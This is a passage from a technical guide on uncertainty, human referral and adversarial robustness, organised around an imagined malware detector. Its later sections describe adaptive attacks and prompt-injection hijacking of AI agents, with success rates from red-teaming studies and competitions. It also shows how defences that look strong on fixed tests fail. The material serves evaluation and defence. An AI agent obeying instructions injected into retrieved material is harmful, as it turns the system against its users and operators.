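The cost rule can refer more files than people can review. With the illustrative numbers, up to 500 files a day could fall between 1% and 80%, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. Five analysts working eight hours a day can review 240. The other 260 would wait, and after five such days the backlog would be 1,300 files, more than five days' work.

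Referral also delays users, who cannot open a file while it is in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore treats the cost of a referral as changing with the backlog. A simple version for the detector is to raise the price of review in the rule until referrals match the team's capacity. Raising it from $10 to $20 narrows the range for referral to between 2% and 60%, which removes the files for which review would have saved the least.

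Reviewers may also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) considers how much work the reviewer has already done when deciding whether to refer a case, and sets lower and upper limits on the reviewer's workload. An operator could estimate this decline by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing accuracy early and late in a shift.

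Reviewers can also pay too little attention to a case when they see the system's verdict first. LaRocco and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. They argue that the risk is greatest when the system has no sound basis for its recommendation, and they propose hiding the recommendation in those cases.

Referring low-confidence cases to an analyst does not catch errors made with high confidence. In the calibration table, 10 wrong verdicts a day have a confidence above 99%, and no analyst sees them. A random audit of 20 files a day from those above 99% would find one error about every seven weeks. If the operator draws the audit from all files instead, it can also provide a fair calibration sample, but collecting 999 files at 20 a day would take 50 days.

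## Measuring uncertainty in language models and agents

Calibration and referral both require a confidence score for each answer. A classifier provides this score directly because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities only to the possible next tokens.

### Why word probabilities mislead

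A model can express the same meaning in different words. When a user asks for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. The entropy over these wordings is 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, although all three name the same city. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin and colleagues that also reports experiments, uses the same three wordings to explain why uncertainty should be computed over meanings.

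Length also distorts the score. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a 20-token answer only 12%. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but can hide high uncertainty about a single token. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token sentence are certain and the tenth, a year, is split evenly between two options. The average entropy is only 0.069 nats per token, even though the year is the one fact the user wanted.

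### Stated confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, including one rented from a provider, and takes only a few extra tokens. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 15 models with 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for an exact word from a well-known book, and some had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

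The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline of random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

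The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had assigned 82.7% confidence to every answer. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model produces its stated confidence the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect how it reached the answer. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can inflate stated confidence further, and that it can shift with what the user seems to want to hear. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats stated confidence as one noisy observation that still needs calibrating.

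In a related method, called self-evaluation, the operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This requires access to token probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the randomness of the model's output switched on.
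2. Use a second model to check whether each pair of answers imply each other, and group those that do.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose the operator of the imagined malware detector uses a language model to explain to analysts what a suspicious file does. Of ten sampled explanations, seven describe ransomware, two describe a password stealer and one describes a harmless installer. Then

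semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802 nats

The maximum for ten answers is 2.303 nats, reached when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark that includes this count-based formula, divides by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers equally.

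A simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group, here 70%. It would also be 70% for groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but semantic entropy would rise to 0.940 nats because the other three answers would each be in their own group.

Sampling takes computation and can miss possible meanings. Generating ten explanations for each of the 240 files that the analysts can review each day would produce 2,400 a day, and each file would have 45 pairs of explanations to compare in both directions. Ten samples also have a 35% chance of missing a meaning that has a 10% probability.

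### How semantic entropy performs in 2026

Semantic entropy dates from papers published in 2023 and 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it detects only confabulations, which are false answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Researchers soon introduced probes as a substitute that requires less computation. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity while the model answers, so it needs only one answer but requires access to the model's internals.

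*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets. The table gives the range of ROC AUC across four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | What it needs | Answering questions | Calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.62–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Contradictions between repeated answers | Text only | 0.63–0.74 | 0.60–0.68 |
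| Semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | 0.68–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Supervised probe (SAPLMA) | Internal activity and labelled examples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.86–0.93 |

On question answering, semantic entropy did worse than average token probability, which needs only one answer per question. The comparison used only five samples per question, so it may understate how well semantic entropy can perform. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples in the same dataset, so an operator without such labels could not expect the same results from it.

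Other tests rank the methods differently. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, and two measures of similarity between repeated answers did best overall. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 methods, semantic entropy came sixth on questions with one right answer. Combining signals may help more than choosing between them. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had a ROC AUC of 0.595, while a combination of 31 features that included it had 0.825.

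Part of the weakness comes from how semantic entropy groups answers. Dong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2027) that "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" fall into separate groups although both can be true. Suppose seven answers say "1926", two say "in the 1920s" and one says "in the early 20th century". Semantic entropy is again 0.802 nats, but the answers don't conflict. Their method counts the vaguer answers as support for the specific answer they are compatible with, which reduces the entropy to zero. If the three groups instead named different years, the method would double the score to 1.604 because every pair conflicts. The method improved ROC AUC over semantic entropy by up to 7.1 percentage points, mostly on questions whose answers had this kind of structure.

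### Consistently wrong answers

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation in SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers.

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine out of ten answers and Canberra in one. The semantic entropy of these answers is only 0.325 nats, so this mostly wrong model looks more certain than the one that produced the 7, 2 and 1 split.

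Their remedy raises the score when the groups look unstable, for example when answers within the largest group differ. In the Sydney example, this raises a normalised score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.58, so the system declines to answer. But the adjustment multiplies the odds of the original score, so a score of zero stays at zero. If all ten answers had been Sydney, the score would have been zero and the system would have given the wrong answer. Detecting that error requires evidence from outside the samples, such as a reference source or a probe trained on similar mistakes.

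### Questions with many right answers

The opposite problem occurs when answers differ but are all correct. For example, if a model is asked ten times for an animal that lives in the desert and names a different one each time, its semantic entropy is 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten answers, even if every answer is right.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured the effect with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one version had a single right answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third omitted information needed to answer it. The paper scored each uncertainty measure on how well it ranked answers by quality, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

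| Questions in the test | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.422 |

Stated confidence was slightly better than semantic entropy on questions with one right answer but much worse on those with several. All the families of methods overstated uncertainty when several answers were valid and understated it when the question was ambiguous. A user who asks an ambiguous question can therefore get a confident answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

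### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

If a question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user what they mean. If the model lacks knowledge, the system should look the answer up or refer the case. Repeated answers from a single model do not show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of asking for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust. A 2024 method by Hou and colleagues adds possible clarifications to such a question and has the model answer each version. The split is

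ambiguity = H(average answer) − average H(answer after clarification)

missing knowledge = average H(answer after clarification)

Suppose the model gives each of the two rocks a 50% probability when asked the original question, which is an entropy of 0.693 nats. If specifying the crust makes it 99% sure of the correct rock each time, the entropy falls to 0.056 nats, and the other 0.637 nats came from ambiguity. If the model stays at 50/50 after each clarification, all 0.693 nats come from missing knowledge. The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble, but the labels are reversed, because disagreement between answers to the clarified questions counts as ambiguity, while disagreement between models in an ensemble counts as missing knowledge.

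The method depends on generating the right clarifications. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tries to find the phrase that makes a question ambiguous, which could help the system decide what to ask about. Its approach separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the methods it was compared with.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a model to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust uncertainty scores. This improved error prediction by more than 10 points for some scores, on the same ranking scale multiplied by 100. Ambiguity was itself hard to predict. On one dataset, individual uncertainty scores predicted it with a ROC AUC of only about 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for predictions based on the model's internal activity.

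Another option is an ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of one shared model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), the system returns a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any adapter assigns to any other answer. If the adapters assign 60–80% to one answer and 10–30% to the next, the system returns only the first. If the ranges are 40–80% and 15–50%, they overlap, so it returns both.

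On multiple-choice questions, this system gave a single answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. However, the rule responds to disagreement between adapters, not to ambiguity. If every adapter assigns a probability of 55% to one meaning and 45% to another, the system confidently chooses the first.

### Uncertainty around an agent

An agent works in steps and depends on information from outside the model. Suppose the imagined operator adds an agent that investigates suspicious files for the analysts.

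| Source | What could go wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A sandbox records different behaviour on a second run | Repeat the run or use another tool |
| Retrieved documents | Two reports about the same malware disagree | Compare their evidence or ask an analyst |
| Memory | The agent saves a guess and later retrieves it as a fact | Save the confidence and date with each note |
| Users | "Clean the machine" could mean removing one file or erasing the disk | Ask before acting |
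| Other agents | Three agents agree because they share the same underlying model | Look for independent evidence |

Most of this uncertainty arises outside the model, so an ensemble of language models would not measure it. Retrieved documents can also contain an attacker's instructions, which require separate defences against prompt injection.

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to actions than to answers. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, and that the same query can return different results if the database has changed. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps would also require 500 generations. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot safely be repeated to measure uncertainty.

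### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability for the whole task, even if its confidence is calibrated at every step. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps whose results depend on one fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated, and multiplying gives 25% for the task. The true probability is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

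Now suppose a task has 20 steps, each 98% reliable, and fails if any step fails.

| How failures occur | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60% |
| Independently | 0.98²⁰ = 67% |
| Always together | 98% |

The step reliabilities alone are compatible with any success rate from 60% to 98%. The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(task succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given step 1 did) × …

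Estimating these probabilities requires records of complete runs, and fewer runs remain free of errors at each later step.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks. They counted a step as correct if it did not move the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the separate success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all were correct, but the observed rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Correct steps tended to occur together, so assuming independence made the agent look less reliable than it was.

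Overconfidence at individual steps can make an agent greatly overestimate its chance of completing a task. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of 20 required steps but is right only 95% of the time, multiplying its stated confidence across the steps gives a 67% chance of success. If errors are independent, the true chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

### Stated confidence over a long task

An operator can ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, instead of multiplying the confidence scores for individual steps. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions that required searching several documents, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B carried out ALFWorld tasks of up to 50 steps.

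The researchers compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone, using data from other runs. The table gives results for the three open-weight models, with steps from all stages of the task pooled.

| Model and task | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: step number | ROC AUC: stated | ROC AUC: step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
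| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step-number baseline. It ranked runs better for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose runs were so short that the step number did no better than chance (ROC AUC 0.495). But its calibration error there was 0.248, far above the baseline's. Its small ranking advantage for Qwen2.5-32B could have been due to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, its ROC AUC was below 0.5, meaning that runs with higher stated confidence were more likely to fail.

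In ALFWorld, the step number helped predict success because successful runs tended to finish early while failing ones continued towards the limit. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, whereas runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. The baseline also had the advantage of learning from past outcomes. Using past outcomes to correct Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence as well reduced its calibration error to 0.008, but raised its ROC AUC only to 0.549.

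Pooling the steps hid how calibration changed during the task. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, although its pooled calibration error was only 0.125. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. All four models were overconfident late in the task, and more so than at the start. The evidence for long tasks comes from two fairly small models in one simulated environment, so a stronger model's errors may be smaller or follow another pattern.

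A single correction for all steps would not solve this problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the pooled calibration error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An operator should compare average confidence with the success rate separately for early and late steps, keeping the sign of the difference so that opposite errors do not cancel. An operator can start with few runs. In the question-answering test, corrections fitted to 25 completed runs improved pooled calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and those fitted to 200 runs almost always did.

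It may be too late to help an agent by the time the outcome of its run looks doubtful. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated more than 84% confidence in that step. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to its position before the mistake, but only 10% of the runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

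The decision to interrupt an agent also depends on whether someone can undo its next action. If both actions had the same 10% chance of error, the investigating agent could open another log file without asking, but should get an analyst's approval before erasing a disk.

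## Describing the attacker and testing defences against one who adapts

Calibration and referral deal with errors that nobody is trying to cause. To find out how the system performs under attack, an operator first has to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. A claim of robustness means little without one, because no system withstands an attacker with unlimited access and resources.

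### Writing a threat model

Most of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from the NIST taxonomy. Its final edition (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) classifies attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's goal, the stage of the attack, what the attacker controls and what the attacker knows.

An attacker may want to make the system give wrong answers that suit them (an integrity violation), stop other people from using it (an availability breakdown), or extract confidential information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets round restrictions on harmful requests.

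An attack can happen during training or use. The attacker may control some of the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. An attacker who controls none of these may still be able to send queries and see the answers.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers to queries. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues note that in fields such as cybersecurity, it matters whether the attacker knows which features the model uses. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testing with it shows how the system would perform in the worst case.

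A description of the attacker should state what the attacker knows about the defence as well as the model. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A secret design may leak, and it is much harder to replace than a password.

The taxonomy has no separate headings for the number of tries or their cost, so the operator has to add them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a threat model to define what counts as success and which goals the attackers pursue. Without those definitions, two attack success rates may measure different things.

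The draft successor to the taxonomy adds an index of attacks on agents, according to NIST. A threat model for an agent also has to state which material the attacker can write to. For example, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write anything into the material an agent retrieves, but cannot change the user's task, the developer's instructions or the model. This attacker knows every detail of the defence except secret credentials.

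### A threat model for the malware detector

The table describes one attacker the imagined operator might face, a criminal who wants to get malware past the detector. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the detector release a malicious file (an integrity violation) |
| What counts as success | The detector releases the file, and the file still does its harm when it runs |
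| Stage | During use |
| Knowledge | Grey box: knows the kinds of features and the defence, and has similar files, but not the model's parameters |
| What the attacker can change | Anything in their own files that leaves the malware working |
| What the attacker sees | Whether the detector blocked the file, but not its probability |
| Number of tries | 10 a day from each customer account |
| Cost and reward | $5 for each revised file, and $2,000 for a success |

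The entry on what the attacker can change defines the set of inputs x′ in the earlier formula for error under attack. If this set is too narrow, the operator will test against an attacker weaker than the real one. The operator needs a separate threat model for a criminal who plants files in the training data, because that attack happens at a different stage and uses different means.

The last entry helps the operator judge whether an attack would be profitable. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker needs 200 tries on average and, at $5 each, spends $1,000 to gain $2,000. The attack would lose money if the chance fell below 0.25% or if each try cost more than $10.

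However, the effort a strong attack takes is a poor reason to run a weak test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. They argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that encryption does.

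### Fixed and adaptive tests

Running a fixed list of known attacks is the easiest way to test a defence, but it overstates security because the attacks were written to beat earlier systems, and developers may have built the new defence with them in mind. Such a list is still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

Suppose the detector blocks all 1,000 files in a public collection of evasive malware. If future attacks were random draws from the same source, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them would succeed. But an attacker who sees a file fail will change it and try again, so the next attack is not a random draw from that source and the 0.3% bound does not apply.

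In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works, see the result of each attempt and revise the attack. A successful attack proves that the defence has a weakness. If every attack fails, the defence may still have a weakness that these testers did not find with the time and tools they had.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes early tests of this kind on an agent that used a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts, while the strongest new attack developed for that model succeeded in 81%. The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase did not come from tailoring attacks to particular tasks.

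Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the twelve.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in June 2026, when they tested seven agent defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. For each defence, they took the most successful attack and measured the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Averaged across the defences, this share rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second small model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

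Adaptation may not account for the whole increase. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running them on every case would have cost too much. With 40 cases, a rate of about 42% for a single defence also has a standard error of about 8 points. For someone choosing a defence, the most important result is that some defences with the lowest rates in the fixed test had rates as high as 50% in the adaptive one.

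*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models in November with defences outside the model switched off. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust. It resisted attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, and in 66% at the largest budget of 320.

Human testers can find attacks that automated testers miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though the number of successes differed sharply.

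*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's theorem to AI. The extension implies that no finite set of guardrails can block every adversarial prompt, so adaptive testing has no natural end.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

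1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5% and N = 250, this is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁰, or 71%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 250 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 71% | 99% |

A defence that blocks 99.5% of attempts gives little protection against a persistent attacker unless something limits the number of tries. Each try has a 0.5% chance of success, so the operator would have to stop the attacker after 10 tries to keep the overall chance below 5%.

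A daily limit only slows the attacker down. At 10 tries a day, 250 tries take 25 days from one account, or one day from 25 accounts. Even an attacker who made one try a day would almost certainly succeed within the detector's three years.

Detecting repeated tries helps more. Suppose the operator has a probability d of recognising each failed try as part of an attack and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds first, with no limit on tries, is

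p / ( p + (1 − p) d )

With p = 0.5% and d = 5%, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being stopped, even though the operator misses 95% of the failed tries. This works only if the operator can link accounts that belong to the same person, because an attacker who comes back under a new identity starts again.

Neither measure affects attempts the operator never sees, such as those against public detection tools, and an attack that works on one system may work on another. In the competition CAISI describes, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

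### When tries are not independent

When tries depend on each other, the true chance of success may be lower or higher than the formula gives. For example, if the detector always gives the same file the same verdict, sending that file 250 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

Goals can also differ in difficulty. Suppose testers make 250 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 125 of the 25,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.5%. If every goal is equally difficult, they should expect to achieve about 71 of the 100. If ten goals each have a 5% chance of success per attempt and the other 90 are impossible, they will achieve only ten, however many attempts they make.

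CAISI's older tests show a similar effect. Repeating attacks on five tasks 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting the chance of success vary between goals according to a beta distribution. The share of goals that still resist then falls as a power of the number of tries:

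share resisting after N tries ≈ share resisting after n tries × (n/N)^a

The exponent a depends on how many goals have a chance of success close to zero on each try, and testers estimate it from the successes and failures in a small test. For example, if 80% of goals are still unmet after 100 tries and a is 0.3, about 40% will be unmet after 1,000. If all goals were equally difficult, only 11% (0.8¹⁰) would be. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a similar power law for repeated attempts at mathematical problems.

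Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict attack success rates after 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so comparing attacks on a single try may mislead an operator who faces persistent attackers.

Their model assumes that the chance of success for each goal stays the same from one try to the next. An attacker who learns from failures can improve that chance. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, 87% of scenarios resisted 150 queries. If every query had the same chance of success in every scenario, 74% (0.87^(320/150)) would have resisted 320 queries, but only 66% did. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would have raised the share above 74%, so the later queries were probably more effective than the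 earlier ones.

### Judging a reported robustness number

The phrase "attack success rate" hides some of these differences. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison on an older language model in which one attack method achieved 89% of its goals and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. Even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

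Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and this judge, often another AI model, makes mistakes. If the true success rate is r, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

measured rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With t = 90% and f = 2%, a true rate of 0.5% becomes a measured rate of 2.4%. False successes matter most when real ones are rare. A judge can also distort a comparison, because its error rates may differ between systems. In one of the paper's examples, two systems with the same true rate of 50% get measured rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

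Suppose a vendor tells the imagined operator that a detector "stops 99.5% of attacks". The operator could ask the following questions.

| Question | Answer that should reduce confidence |
|---|---|
| What does the percentage count? | Single attempts, when the operator cares whether an attacker ever succeeds |
| How many tries did the attacker have at each goal? | One, or a different number for each product compared |
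| Did the attacker know the defence and revise the attack? | No, the test used a published list |
| Who attacked, and with what budget? | The vendor's own staff, for an afternoon |
| Does the threat model match the operator's? | The test attacker could change only a file's header |
| How many cases were there, and who chose them? | A few dozen, which the vendor selected after seeing results |
| Who judged success, and how often were they wrong? | A program whose errors nobody measured |
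| What were the results for the most harmful goals? | The vendor has only an average over all goals |
| How well does the system do its ordinary work with the defence on? | It blocks many of the 9,900 harmless files that arrive each day |
| When was the test, and on which version? | Before the last retraining |

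## Preventing attacks through training, certificates and clean data

The criminal in the detector's threat model changes files while the detector is in use, and another attacker might poison the training data by planting files in it. Developers can train a model to resist changed inputs, and can sometimes prove that a small enough change will not alter its answer. To prevent poisoning, they can control what enters the training set and limit how much any one record affects the model.

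### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the earlier formula for error under attack as the goal of training. The objective is

min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody can check every version x′ that the attacker could make, so developers approximate the maximum with a search of K steps, as Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) describe in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. Training repeats this loop:

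1. Take a batch of training examples and give each one a small random change within the allowed limit.
2. Calculate which direction of change would raise the loss fastest and move a short way in that direction. If the change now exceeds the limit, pull it back. Do this K times.
3. Adjust the model so that it does better on the changed examples, keeping their original labels.
4. Start again with a new batch, because the adjusted model has different weak points.

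Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a training run with K = 10 takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares more than 120 models on standard image tests. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an old copy of the leaderboard, in which a 2023 model ranks first. That model, trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, correctly classified 93.27% of ordinary images and 71.07% of images under attack.

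*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones. The highest accuracy it reports for CIFAR-10 under attack is 64%, so it may cover a different selection of models.

| Test | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Ordinary reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27–64% | 82–94% | 99.44% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 26–64% | 50–84% | 93.58% |

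On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, even the most accurate robust models made about ten times as many mistakes as the reference model. Differences in network design can explain part of such a gap, but *VanillaBench* also found a substantial loss of accuracy between models of the same design. For the imagined detector, raising false alarms from 1% to 2% of harmless files would add 99 alarms a day, or more than 16 hours of analysts' time. Sournac and colleagues also found that several training methods made models harder to fool but worse at ranking their answers by confidence.

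The scores under attack are best read as upper limits, because RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, is a fixed collection of attacks, and other attacks could lower the scores. RobustBench also accepts adaptive tests.

### Why robustness may not carry over

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the changes that its search for attacks is allowed to make. Suppose two detectors multiply each feature of a file by a weight, add up the results, and label the file malicious if the total is positive. One gives 100 features a weight of 0.1 each, while the other uses a single feature with a weight of 1. Both give a certain malicious file a score of 0.8.

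| What the attacker changes | Score with 100 features | Score with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by 0.1 | 0.8 − 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Any one feature, by 5 | 0.8 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 5 = −4.2 |

Training against small changes to every feature would favour the single-feature detector, which fails completely when the attacker makes one large change.

The ranking of real models can also change from one test to another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports scores for image models on common corruptions, such as blur, and on a test involving objects. Lower scores are better on both. One model scored 39.3 on corruptions and 7.6 on the object test, while another scored 25.1 on corruptions and 28.6 on the object test.

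A limit on the size of the change describes malware attackers poorly, because they can make any change that leaves the program working. A developer would have to search over such edits and run a sample of the edited files to confirm that they still work. Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when they train models to ignore injected instructions, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways.

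### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training provides no proof that a model will resist attack, because the search for harmful changes to an input may miss the worst one. Randomized smoothing provides such a proof for a limited kind of change. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

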